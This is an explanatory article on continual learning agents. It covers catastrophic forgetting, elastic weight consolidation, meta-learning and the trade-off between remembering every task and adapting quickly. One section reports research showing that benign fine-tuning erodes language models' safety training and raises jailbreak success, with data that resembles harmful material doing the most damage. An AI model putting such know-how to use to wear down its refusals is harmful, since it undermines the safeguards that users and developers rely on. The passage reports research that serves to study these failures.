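# Must a continual learning agent remember every task? Retention and quick adaptation as rival goals

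## What is a continual learning agent, and what does it mean for it to forget?

A continual learning agent is a computer program that learns from a long stream of changing tasks and whose training never ends. One example is a robot that learns to open doors, then to sort parcels, then to open doors in a different building. Most such agents run on neural networks, which tend to lose some of what they learned before when they train on something new. In the extreme case, called *catastrophic forgetting*, training on new tasks causes a large, rapid loss of performance on old ones. *Retention* is how well an agent still performs on earlier tasks when tested without retraining.

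### Reinforcement learning and streams of tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At every time step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that may be zero or negative. It aims to gather as much reward as possible over time. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Many agents also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the future reward that follows a given action in a given state. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1.

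One common way to learn such estimates is Q-learning. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, the agent changes its estimate *Q* as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the agent closes a fraction $\alpha$ of that gap. In a small problem, *Q* can be a table with one entry for every state and action. Larger problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network computes the estimates instead. These agents usually also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience. They train on mixed batches drawn from it because consecutive moments are too similar to make good training data on their own.

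A *task* here is a stretch of experience during which the environment and the reward stay fixed. In the most general case, the states, actions, rewards and dynamics can all change over time, and *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives each of them a time index. Benchmarks usually divide the stream into blocks, hold everything constant within each block, and change mainly the reward and the dynamics between blocks.

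Some experiments give the agent a label each time the task changes, so it can, for instance, switch to weights it reserves for that task. Others don't announce the change, and the agent has to detect it from its data alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, consider forgetting harder to prevent when changes are unannounced. According to Pan and colleagues, some researchers use the term "continual reinforcement learning" only for unannounced changes and call the rest "semi-continual".

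### How training on a new task overwrites an old one

What a neural network has learned sits in its weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. Training measures the network's error on some data as a loss *L*, works out the gradient (the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Suppose training on task A has brought the weights to a point $\theta_A^*$ where the loss on A is low. From now on all the data come from task B, and each update is

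$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss on A appears nowhere in this rule. Every weight that contributes to the error on B will move, whether or not A depends on it, and no term in the update registers the damage.

A unit with only two weights can forget. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 0. Task A requires output 1 when the input is (1, 1). Gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), which solves the task. Task B requires output 0 when the input is (1, 0). Only $w_1$ affects that output, so training on B lowers $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.5. This solves B but reduces the output on A from 1 to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks, but training on B alone can't reach them because it never changes $w_2$.

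How much A's loss rises depends on the direction the weights move as well as how far. Close to $\theta_A^*$ the gradient of A's loss is near zero, and a shift $\Delta$ in the weights raises that loss by roughly $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta$, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The loss barely changes in some directions and rises steeply in others. Real networks can be less well behaved than this approximation. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes "weight cliffs", where even a short move destroys earlier learning.

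Training on A and B together avoids the problem because each update then depends on both losses. A reinforcement learning agent that faces tasks in sequence does not get that mixture automatically. Once the task changes, its actions generate only new experience, which gradually replaces the older experience in a replay buffer of limited size.

### From addition facts to Atari games

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) are generally credited with bringing the effect to researchers' attention. According to French's review, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network in one experiment on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within one to five trials on the new set, correct answers on the old set dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more trials the figure was 1%,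 and by 15 trials the network got none right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but gradually.

A network that scores zero on a test of old material may still retain some of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and often found that a network that seemed to have lost everything recovered it after very little retraining. Later work found cases where more had been lost. French discusses a similar contrast in rats that learned to expect food after a fixed delay. Rats that learned a 40-second delay, then an 8-second one, then 40 seconds again learned the 40-second delay no faster the second time. Rats that had first learned both delays side by side could switch between them quickly afterwards.

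The name "continual learning" came from a different concern. Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, defined it as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind", with each skill building on earlier ones. Ring's agent, CHILD, solved complicated tasks quickly, then used the skills it had gained to learn similar but harder tasks even faster. Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, argued that a robot facing many tasks over its lifetime should learn what stays constant across them and transfer it to new tasks, because otherwise it could not learn to act in complex settings in a reasonable time. In both accounts, old skills matter because they help later learning, and neither definition requires retesting the agent on every old task.

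That requirement is explicit in the paper behind much of the current field. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, define continual learning as learning consecutive tasks "without forgetting how to perform previously trained tasks". Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_B + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\big(F_1 d_1^2 + F_2 d_2^2 + \dots + F_n d_n^2\big)$$

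Here $d_i$ is how far weight *i* has moved from its value at the end of task A, and *n* is the number of weights. The penalty acts like a spring tying each weight to its old value. The stiffness $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum matches the second derivative of A's loss, so the springs are stiffer for weights that A's loss is more sensitive to. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues relied on the network being large, because a large network has many weight settings that solve B, and one of them probably lies close to $\theta_A^*$.

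They first tested EWC on handwritten digits, making new tasks by scrambling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved them much better but left too little freedom to learn new ones properly, while EWC managed both. For reinforcement learning, they drew ten Atari games at random and had one agent play them in turn, with returns to earlier games. Each game's score was capped at 1, which meant human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With plain gradient descent, the total stayed below 1 and the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, but with EWC it learned several. The agent had to infer which game it was playing, and giving it the true label helped only modestly. It also had a few game-specific parameters in each layer and a separate short-term buffer for each game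 it recognised, so the penalty was not solely responsible for the result.

### Remedies and the stability-plasticity dilemma

EWC is one of a family of methods that *penalise changes* to weights that matter for old tasks. A second family, which includes progressive networks, gives tasks *separate parameters*. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes how each new task in a progressive network gets its own column of weights, with connections that let it use features from earlier columns. *Rehearsal*, also called replay, trains the network on stored or generated past experience while it learns something new.

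All of these methods have drawbacks. The number of columns grows with the number of tasks, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought rehearsal impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of memories would have to grow in proportion. Penalties slow learning somewhat. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested EWC on scrambled and rotated digits in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC again substantially reduced forgetting and slightly reduced the network's efficiency at learning new tasks.

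The two-weight unit shows where that cost comes from. Task A is equally sensitive to both weights, so EWC penalizes changes to both equally. With half the squared error as the loss and $\lambda = 1$, training on B brings $w_1$ to 0.25 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.5, which gives each task an error of 0.25. Rehearsing A's single example alongside B's would instead lead to (0, 1) and no error on either task. A large network has more room to avoid such compromises, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid them.

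This tension is the *stability-plasticity dilemma*, which *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) traces to Carpenter and Grossberg (1987). A learning system needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep the old. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) places catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and "entrenchment" at the other, where early learning becomes so fixed that the system barely learns later material. In the paper's simulations of word learning, entrenchment could be switched on and off with a small constant in the training rule that keeps a unit's weights adjustable even when its output is close to 0 or 1. Words the network saw early had no lasting advantage when the constant was 0.1, but setting it to 0 restored the advantage and made those words much harder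 to erase. Networks can drift toward entrenchment over a long training run, a problem called loss of plasticity.

Pan and colleagues add a third demand, scalability. The dilemma arises because one agent of limited size has to handle every task. With unlimited memory and computing power, an agent could avoid it by storing all its data and training a separate model for each task.

### A measured case: forgetting the way through a maze

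To help predict which new tasks will do the most damage, Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether forgetting depends on how much the new task differs from the old. The work is a master's thesis from University College London, finished in September 2023 and online only since August 2026. Graham's agent had to cross a maze from its western edge to its eastern edge in as few steps as possible. It trained for 2,500 episodes on an original maze and 2,500 more on an altered version, then was tested on the original again. Graham measured forgetting as the difference in the number of steps the agent needed in the original maze before and after the second round of training. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three maze sizes, with ten degrees of alteration, and scored the difference between mazes by averaging two geometric distance measures.

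The agent used tabular Q-learning, so it had no shared weights to overwrite. But the mazes shared one set of labels for junctions and turns, so training in the altered maze rewrote table entries that the old route relied on. The results varied widely, especially in the smallest mazes. Most differences in step count were small, but some reached about 7,000 steps. In the two smaller maze sizes, average forgetting was highest for the most similar mazes, fell by about half as the difference grew, and rose again for very different ones. The largest size did not show this pattern. Graham found no statistically significant effect of task difference alone, and suggests that difference and complexity act together.

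The measure explains some of the scatter. Graham took the absolute value of the change in steps, so an agent that improved on the original maze would count as having forgotten. The agent still chose its turns partly at random during the test, and an unlucky walk could add many steps that had nothing to do with memory. The sample also had few very different mazes. Two neural network studies that Graham cites, from 2020 and 2021, found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, and a table-based agent in small mazes differs too much from a neural network to overturn those results. The thesis does show that forgetting can be severe without a neural network, and that the same procedure can cause almost no forgetting in one run and thousands of extra steps in another.

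Experiments like Graham's aim to explain any drop in performance on the old task and, if possible, prevent it. Many researchers hold that a continual learning agent should still perform well on every task it has met. Others hold that it should do as well as it can at each moment of its life, so forgetting an old task matters only when it reduces the agent's later reward.

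## How does remembering every task differ from adapting quickly?

Researchers who prioritize remembering every task will often grade the same agent differently from those who prioritize adapting quickly. An agent can remember everything and still earn little reward because it spent most of its life learning. It is also possible to earn a lot of reward while forgetting each task as soon as the next one starts.

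### Three objectives

Let $P_i(\theta)$ be an agent's performance on task *i* when its network has weights $\theta$, for example the reward it can expect per episode. Suppose the agent has trained on tasks 1 to *k* in turn and ended with weights $\theta_k$. Its *average performance over all tasks seen so far* is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i(\theta_k)$$

Every task counts equally, no matter how long ago the agent encountered it or whether it will return. Every test uses the same weights $\theta_k$, with no retraining in between. The formula does not include the time the agent took to learn.

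A different objective is *performance on a new task after m updates*:

$$M_m(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{i\sim p}\big[\,P_i\big(U_i^m(\phi)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the set of weights the agent starts from, $U_i^m(\phi)$ is the set it reaches after *m* updates on data from task *i*, and the expectation averages over tasks drawn from a distribution *p*. The search for a good $\phi$ is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. The standard example is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML runs two loops. The inner loop takes one or a few gradient steps on a task, and the outer loop then adjusts the starting point:

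$$\theta_i = \phi - \alpha\nabla L_i(\phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta\,\nabla_\phi \sum_i L_i(\theta_i)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer loop measures the loss at the adapted weights $\theta_i$ but updates $\phi$. MAML therefore trains $\phi$ so that a short step from it gives a low loss, and $\phi$ itself need not perform well on any task.

A network with a single weight shows how much this matters. Let task 1 have loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and task 2 have loss $2(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The best fixed compromise is $\theta = 0.8$, with an average loss of 0.2. If the network can instead take one gradient step on each task with $\alpha = 0.25$, the best starting point is 0, because the step reaches 1 from anywhere on task 2 but closes only a quarter of the distance to 0 on task 1. Starting from 0, the average loss is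 1.0 before adaptation, five times that of the compromise, but zero after one step on either task. Starting from 0.8, the average loss after one step is 0.09.

Meta-learning experiments usually draw their training and test tasks from roughly the same fixed distribution. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022) point out that the mix of tasks isn't really changing, which makes the problem easier than a continual one.

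The last objective is *average lifetime reward*:

$$\bar R_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time step *t* and *T* is the length of the agent's life. Low rewards during learning count in full. Nobody retests the agent on old tasks, so a forgotten task lowers the score only if it comes back, or if something the agent lost with it would have helped elsewhere. Lanzillotta and Samiei (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, use the error version of this measure and argue that putting retention first can slow adaptation.

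### A keeper and a quick learner

Two invented agents illustrate the difference. A *keeper* needs 40 episodes to learn a task and never forgets it. A *quick learner* needs only 10 but forgets the task when it switches to another. Each agent earns 0 per episode until it has learned the current task and 1 per episode after that.

Suppose both agents face four new tasks of 100 episodes each. The keeper earns 60 per task, or 240 out of a possible 400, so its lifetime reward averages 0.60 per episode. The quick learner earns 90 per task and averages 0.90. But the keeper does better on a final test of all four tasks, passing every one, while the quick learner passes only the last.

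Now suppose two tasks alternate over 20 visits of 20 episodes each, again 400 episodes in total. The keeper's progress carries over between visits. It earns nothing in its first two visits to each task and full reward from then on, for an average of 0.80. The quick learner has to relearn the task for half of every visit, so it averages 0.50.

| | Keeper | Quick learner |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a new task after 10 episodes | 0 | 1 |
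| Four new tasks: final average over tasks seen | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Four new tasks: lifetime reward | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Two alternating tasks: final average over tasks seen | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Two alternating tasks: lifetime reward | 0.80 | 0.50 |

So none of the three objectives implies another. The keeper has perfect retention in both streams but adapts slowly, and it gets less reward than the quick learner when there are four new tasks. The quick learner always adapts faster but retains less, and it gets less reward than the keeper when tasks alternate. A high lifetime reward also doesn't show which ability produced it, since the quick learner gets 0.90 without retention and the keeper gets 0.80 without adapting quickly.

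The keeper loses 40 episodes of reward per task, once, while the quick learner loses 10 per visit. They tie when each task gets four visits, and the keeper earns more when there are more visits, as long as each lasts at least 10 episodes. In shorter visits the quick learner earns nothing. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of average reward in which the agent's life never ends. If the two tasks alternate forever, the keeper's average approaches 1.0 because its 80 lost episodes become negligible, while the quick learner's stays at 0.50. If every task is new, the keeper stays at 0.60 and the quick learner at 0.90, however long they live.

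The example assumes that the agent with the better memory learns four times more slowly. Real agents need not slow down that much to remember more. When Loke and colleagues tested EWC, for instance, it reduced efficiency on new tasks only slightly.

Some designers give up memory on purpose. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a method that makes no active attempt to retain earlier knowledge, because it assumes that anything in a robot's surroundings can change and make that knowledge false. In one experiment, the friction of a car's rear tyres changes. An algorithm that kept training on experience from before the change might take longer to stop cornering too fast. The paper acknowledges that the robot may adapt less efficiently when an old situation returns, and it recommends training on several tasks together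 when designers know the changes in advance and expect them to recur.

Choosing the size of a replay buffer involves a similar tradeoff. According to *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), a buffer that is too small causes high and unstable forgetting, but one that is too large replays outdated experience and makes learning less efficient.

### Can fast relearning replace memory?

The quick learner relearns each task from scratch at every visit. Suppose instead that it needed 10 episodes to learn a task the first time and only 2 to relearn it on each later visit. Its final average would stay at 0.50, because it would still fail an unannounced test on whichever of the two alternating tasks it had just left. But its lifetime reward would rise from 0.50 to 0.86, above the keeper's 0.80. The keeper would earn more only if each task came up more than 16 times.

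This reduction in learning time is called *savings*. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, call the measure "relearning" and trace it to Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human memory, first published in 1885. Hetherington and Seidenberg's tests of old material relied on the same idea. If a network takes $n_1$ steps to master a task and $n_3$ steps to master it again after training on another, a ratio $n_1/n_3$ above 1 means that the network retained something from the first round of training. Ashley and colleagues consider this measure much more important than retention in some problems, such as those where limited resources make forgetting inevitable and the agent must recover quickly.

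Ashley and colleagues compared four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. They trained small networks on images from four classes, either handwritten digits or items of clothing. Each network learned to tell the first two classes apart, then the other two, then went through both pairs again. Each phase ended when running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps in a row. Plain gradient descent had the best relearning score on both the digits and the clothing. RMSProp retained far more than the other three on the digits, but on the clothing every optimiser scored below 0.001 on retention, so that test could hardly separate them. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting both retention and relearning.

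The ratio of relearning time to initial learning time can also mislead, because average lifetime reward depends on the relearning time itself. An agent that takes 100 episodes to learn a task and 20 to recover it has a better ratio than one that takes 10 and then 5, yet it loses four times as much reward each time the task returns.

He, Sygnowski and colleagues (2019), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*, made "faster remembering" an explicit goal. They started from cases where perfect retention is impossible. If an image of a 3 should get one label in task A and a different label in task B, no fixed mapping from images to labels can satisfy both, so the agent has to find out which task it is facing. Their method does this using a small batch of recent examples, called the context. They treat MAML's inner loop as one way to do this, since a few gradient steps on the context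 turn the general starting weights into weights for the current task.

Their test combines the first two objectives. After training on *k* tasks in sequence, the network gets one batch from each task and takes five gradient steps before its score counts:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i\big(U_i^5(\phi_k)\big)$$

He and colleagues made five tasks from the same handwritten digits by shuffling the labels. They gave the meta-learners and two ordinary learners five steps on the context. One ordinary learner used Adam, a standard optimiser, and the other used Bayesian gradient descent, which slows changes to weights that matter for earlier learning. Both ordinary learners scored at chance on every task except the last, but the meta-learners recovered the old tasks within their five steps. When He and colleagues repeated the tasks, the meta-learners were almost perfect one iteration after each switch,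 while the ordinary learners had to learn each task again. On ten alphabets of handwritten characters, the meta-learners with one shared output layer did about as well as Bayesian gradient descent with a separate output layer for each alphabet. All these problems were supervised, and He and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work.

Their test still came at the end of training. Caccia, Rodriguez and colleagues (2020), in *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation*, proposed a setting called OSAKA that scores every prediction as the agent makes it. If $L_t$ is the loss on the data that arrive at step *t*, the two ways of scoring are

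$$\text{online: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{final: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta_T)$$

The online score evaluates the agent on data using the weights it had when that data arrived, while the final score uses the last weights for all the data. Caccia, Rodriguez and colleagues call requiring an agent to retain its performance on all previous tasks "an unrealistic constraint", particularly when computing power is limited. They add that the online score also rewards stability, because tasks return in OSAKA and a stable agent recovers its old performance sooner.

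An OSAKA agent first trains on a set of tasks and then faces a stream that mixes them with unfamiliar ones, without warning when the task changes. At each step the current task continues with probability $\alpha$, so a task lasts 50 steps on average when $\alpha$ is 0.98 and 10 steps when it is 0.90. The paper introduces Continual-MAML for this setting, which has slow weights $\phi$ and fast weights $\theta$. The fast weights adapt to the current task. When a jump in the loss signals a switch, the agent discards them and adapts a new set from $\phi$. It changes $\phi$ mainly when its predictions are badly wrong, since that suggests a new kind of task.

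The table shows average online accuracy, in percent, on a stream of printed symbols and a stream of photographs. MetaBGD, one of the methods from He and colleagues, applies Bayesian gradient descent to MAML's starting point.

| Stream and average stretch | MAML, starting point fixed | MetaBGD | Continual-MAML, basic | Continual-MAML, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, 50 steps | 71.2 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 86.3 |
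| Symbols, 10 steps | 69.3 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 76.3 |
| Photographs, 50 steps | 59.3 | 55.9 | 61.4 | 69.1 |
| Photographs, 10 steps | 60.4 | 46.8 | 53.7 | 53.4 |

The full method won clearly in three of the four cases. In the symbol stream, most of its advantage came from unfamiliar tasks, such as identifying fonts instead of characters. On those tasks it reached 72.0% with the longer stretches, compared with 37.9% for MAML. But with photographs and short stretches, MAML did better by keeping its starting point fixed, which the paper attributes to MAML's greater stability.

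Bayesian gradient descent helped in He and colleagues' experiments but mostly hurt in the OSAKA experiments. Replacing MetaBGD with the basic Continual-MAML, which doesn't use Bayesian gradient descent, raised accuracy in five of six experiments and cut computation by 80%. The difference in scoring probably explains much of this. He and colleagues tested the agent on every old task after it had seen each task once. In OSAKA, old tasks keep returning and refresh the agent's knowledge, and every step of slow learning lowers its score.

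### 3RL: working out the task from recent experience

An agent can also adapt without gradient steps. A recurrent neural network carries a summary of what it has just seen from one time step to the next, so its behaviour can change within an episode while its weights stay the same. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent that adapts this way, called 3RL, for replay-based recurrent reinforcement learning.

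At each step, 3RL's recurrent network reads the last *h* states, actions and rewards and produces a summary $z_t$:

$$z_t = \text{RNN}\big(\{(s_i, a_i, r_i)\}_{i=t-h-1}^{t-1}\big)$$

The policy $\pi(a \mid s_t, z_t)$ then chooses an action from the current state and the summary, and the value estimate $Q(s_t, a, z_t)$ also takes both. The agent never receives a task label. If a robot arm pulls on a handle and earns no reward, that experience enters the summary and the policy can switch to pushing.

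3RL also stores experience from earlier tasks and rehearses it. If every task got an equal share of the computation, 90% would go to old tasks by the tenth task. Some runs therefore capped the old tasks' combined share at 80%.

Caccia, Mueller and colleagues tested whether learning to adapt works better than memorising a solution for each task. They expected adaptation to do better where memorising is hard, and by a wider margin when tasks come one after another, because an agent that has learned to adapt should suffer less from forgetting. One set of experiments used an artificial problem in which the agent moves towards the peak of a mathematical function that differs from task to task. They varied the number of tasks, the number of dimensions and the length of training over some 80,000 runs. Other experiments used simulated robot arms that push, grasp and open things. The two robot benchmarks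 were CW10, which has 10 tasks with a million steps each, and MW20, which has 20 tasks with half a million steps each.

No task returns in these experiments, and the main score, average success over *all* tasks, is a version of $A_k$, the retention objective. But 3RL does not have to know which task it faces when an episode begins. It can use the first few steps of a test to identify the task.

On both robot benchmarks, 3RL beat every other continual learner tested, including agents that received task labels. On MW20, it was also the only method to match a version of itself trained on all 20 tasks at once. In the artificial problem, 3RL did better than the other methods when training was short or the number of dimensions was high. Contrary to the original hypothesis, its lead did not depend on the number of tasks. No method stood out among the best-tuned 10% of runs, so 3RL's advantage on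 this problem was more in robustness than in peak performance.

The team also looked for the cause. In the robot experiments, average success was higher when the gradients within a batch agreed more, with a correlation of -0.75 between success and a measure of their disagreement. The proposed explanation is that the summary lets one network act differently in similar states, so learning to push a door interferes less with having learned to pull it. The recurrent network did not learn single tasks any better, and its weights, like those of all the replay methods, changed more as tasks accumulated.

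In the first version of the paper, from May 2022, the continual learners mastered only four of the ten tasks in CW10. 3RL learned three of those four faster than networks trained separately on each task, even though it spent most of its computation on old experience. The exception was the first task, where no earlier learning could help. Separate networks were still the best choice for performance on a single task. That version concludes that the results call into question the need for tools that reduce forgetting. But 3RL uses one of those tools, rehearsal, so the large gain from adding recurrence to it is not evidence that an agent could drop rehearsal.

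### What a fast adapter still has to keep

All of these methods move memory to another part of the agent. MAML can recover a task in five steps only if its starting point stays good. That starting point is usually trained by sampling many tasks at once, and He and colleagues protect it because, they note, it is itself exposed to catastrophic forgetting when tasks arrive one at a time. Continual-MAML discards its fast weights freely but restricts when its slow weights change. In 3RL, the summary $z_t$ changes constantly, but the weights that compute and use it have to keep working for every task, and rehearsal maintains them.

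An agent that adapts quickly can therefore discard its finished solution to a task and keep a good starting point or a way of learning. This works when tasks share enough structure for one starting point to suit them all, such as when every task involves reaching, grasping and pushing with a robot arm. If tasks have little in common, the agent has to store more about each one or learn more from scratch. The agent also has to stay able to learn. The quick learner's figure of 10 episodes depends on its network being as trainable on the hundredth task as on the first, and loss of plasticity can make the network less trainable.

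### Two definitions of the problem

Khetarpal and colleagues describe a continual learner by listing seven abilities. It should:

1. learn online;
2. learn skills while solving the tasks it meets;
3. manage without task labels;
4. learn incrementally, with no fixed training set;
5. learn behaviours it can build on later;
6. retain abilities it has already learned;
7. adapt efficiently to changes and recover quickly.

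The list includes both retention and quick adaptation but gives no way to weigh one against the other. Its last item, quick recovery, already allows for some forgetting, since an agent that never lost anything would have little use for it. Khetarpal and colleagues write that although agents must resist catastrophic forgetting, it is "not immediately clear" that they must perform well on every task they have seen. Their example is a person who learned tennis young, stopped practising and no longer plays well.

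Abel and colleagues call a reinforcement learning problem continual if the best agents never stop learning, a definition that doesn't mention retention. They first choose a *basis*, a set of simple behaviours such as all the policies that a given network can represent. An agent learns by switching from one member of the basis to another in response to experience. It has stopped learning if it behaves like a single member from some point on. The problem is continual if every agent that achieves the best possible performance, which can be measured by average reward, keeps switching forever.

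In their example, an agent moves around a grid whose walls and rewards belong to one of 10 hidden layouts. The layout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing at each step. Each layout has a different best policy, so an agent that settles on one policy will be wrong after the next switch. Abel and colleagues ran Q-learning 250 times with a constant step size and 250 times with a step size that shrank to zero. The agent with the constant step size, which kept learning, earned more on average. Neither agent has a mechanism for remembering old layouts. Because layouts recur, an agent that could store and recognise all 10 should earn more still, but under this definition memory is valuable only if it increases reward.

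The definition also leaves out some problems that retention researchers study. Abel and colleagues state that a stream is not a continual problem if one fixed classifier in the basis is optimal for all of it. The scrambled digits that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used to test EWC would therefore not count, provided one network can classify every scrambling as well as possible. Forgetting is still a serious obstacle for a network that learns the scramblings one by one. Under this definition, though, forgetting results from how the network learns and has no bearing on whether the problem requires endless learning.

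Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the choice of basis, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. If the basis contains only policies without memory, 3RL with frozen weights keeps switching between them as its summary changes, so it counts as a continual learner. If the basis contains every setting of the recurrent network's weights, the same agent is one fixed member of the basis and has stopped learning. Abel and colleagues reply that the choice is less arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computation determine which networks and learning rules a designer can use.

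Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the definition to systems already in use. They distinguish features that make a *problem* continual, such as changing surroundings or goals, from difficulties of a particular *solution*, such as catastrophic forgetting. One of their cases is Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code edits and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect fresh feedback and deploy an updated model every one and a half to two hours. The program made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Another case is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system for matching drivers to riders keeps learning from the results of its own decisions and brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. These figures measure how well a system serves its current users, so forgetting last year's coding conventions or traffic patterns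 would not lower them until those conventions or patterns came back.

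## Is forgetting an old task always a failure?

Last year's coding conventions and traffic patterns may never come back. A designer who lets an agent forget them is assuming they won't, and the case for full retention starts from the premise that such assumptions are hard to judge.

### The case for keeping everything

Nobody can reliably forecast which tasks will return. A warehouse robot that hasn't handled glass bottles for two years may get a pallet of them tomorrow because a customer has changed suppliers. The robot's history is weak evidence because it contains few returns of any rare task, and the robot usually can't observe the decisions that bring a task back. The amount of forgetting is also hard to predict, as Graham's maze experiments showed. A designer who aims for the agent to remember every task doesn't have to guess which ones it will need.

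How often a task comes up is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Most airline pilots will never lose an engine on a passenger flight, but airlines keep testing them on engine failure because one bad response could kill everyone on board. An agent that practises only what it meets every day will lose these rarely used but critical skills first.

Arguments for quick adaptation depend on the agent being able to relearn what it has lost. In reinforcement learning, relearning means trial and error, and some errors do permanent damage. A self-driving car that has forgotten how to brake on ice would have to relearn this while driving on ice. It may have first learned in a simulator or with a human ready to take over, and neither may be available the second time. Sometimes the old environment and its data no longer exist. The relearning scores of Ashley and colleagues and the five gradient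 steps that He and colleagues allowed both require fresh examples of the old task.

Finally, after a hospital or regulator tests and approves a system, people rely on it to keep doing what it did in the test. If the system keeps learning, it may lose some of those abilities, and people might not notice in everyday use until they need one that is missing.

### How fine-tuning wears away safety training

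Researchers have measured this last problem in language models. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, test it and release it. Their customers often *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own purposes. Even when those examples are harmless and have nothing to do with safety, this training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

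*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that accept spoken input, using four harmless datasets for fine-tuning and two safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of *jailbreaks*, attempts to get a model to comply with a harmful request, from below 10% to as much as 87.12%. The highest rate came from recordings that the researchers had filtered for their closeness to harmful material, so a typical customer's data would probably do less damage.

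Even fine-tuning on ordinary data can do some damage to a model's safety. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), earlier researchers found that a version of the Llama 2 chat model became less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems. Others found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work that found training weakened safety when it used harmless examples chosen because their internal representations or gradients resembled those of harmful ones. As with other forgetting, the damage depends on which way the new data move the weights, and someone reading the data may see no connection with the ability the model loses.

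More training doesn't always repair the loss. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on face images and then, when asked about a picture, described an unrelated skydiving scene. An automated judge gave this answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless examples, the model's answer to the same question scored 55 and was still judgmental and stereotypical. This single example shows only that recovery can be incomplete.

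Jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses. They can't show whether fine-tuning has erased what the model learned in safety training or has only stopped the model from applying it. If the model still retains what it learned, a little retraining might restore its refusals, but until then it is no safer for the people who rely on it than if the learning had been erased.

### Maximising reward under a compute limit

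The opposing case comes from Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in print in 2025. They propose that a continual learning agent should maximise

$$\bar r_\pi = \liminf_{T\to\infty}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{t+1}\Big] \quad \text{subject to a limit on computation per time step}$$

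This is the average lifetime reward of an agent that follows policy $\pi$ and runs forever. The "lim inf" takes the lowest value that the average keeps returning to, in case the average never converges.

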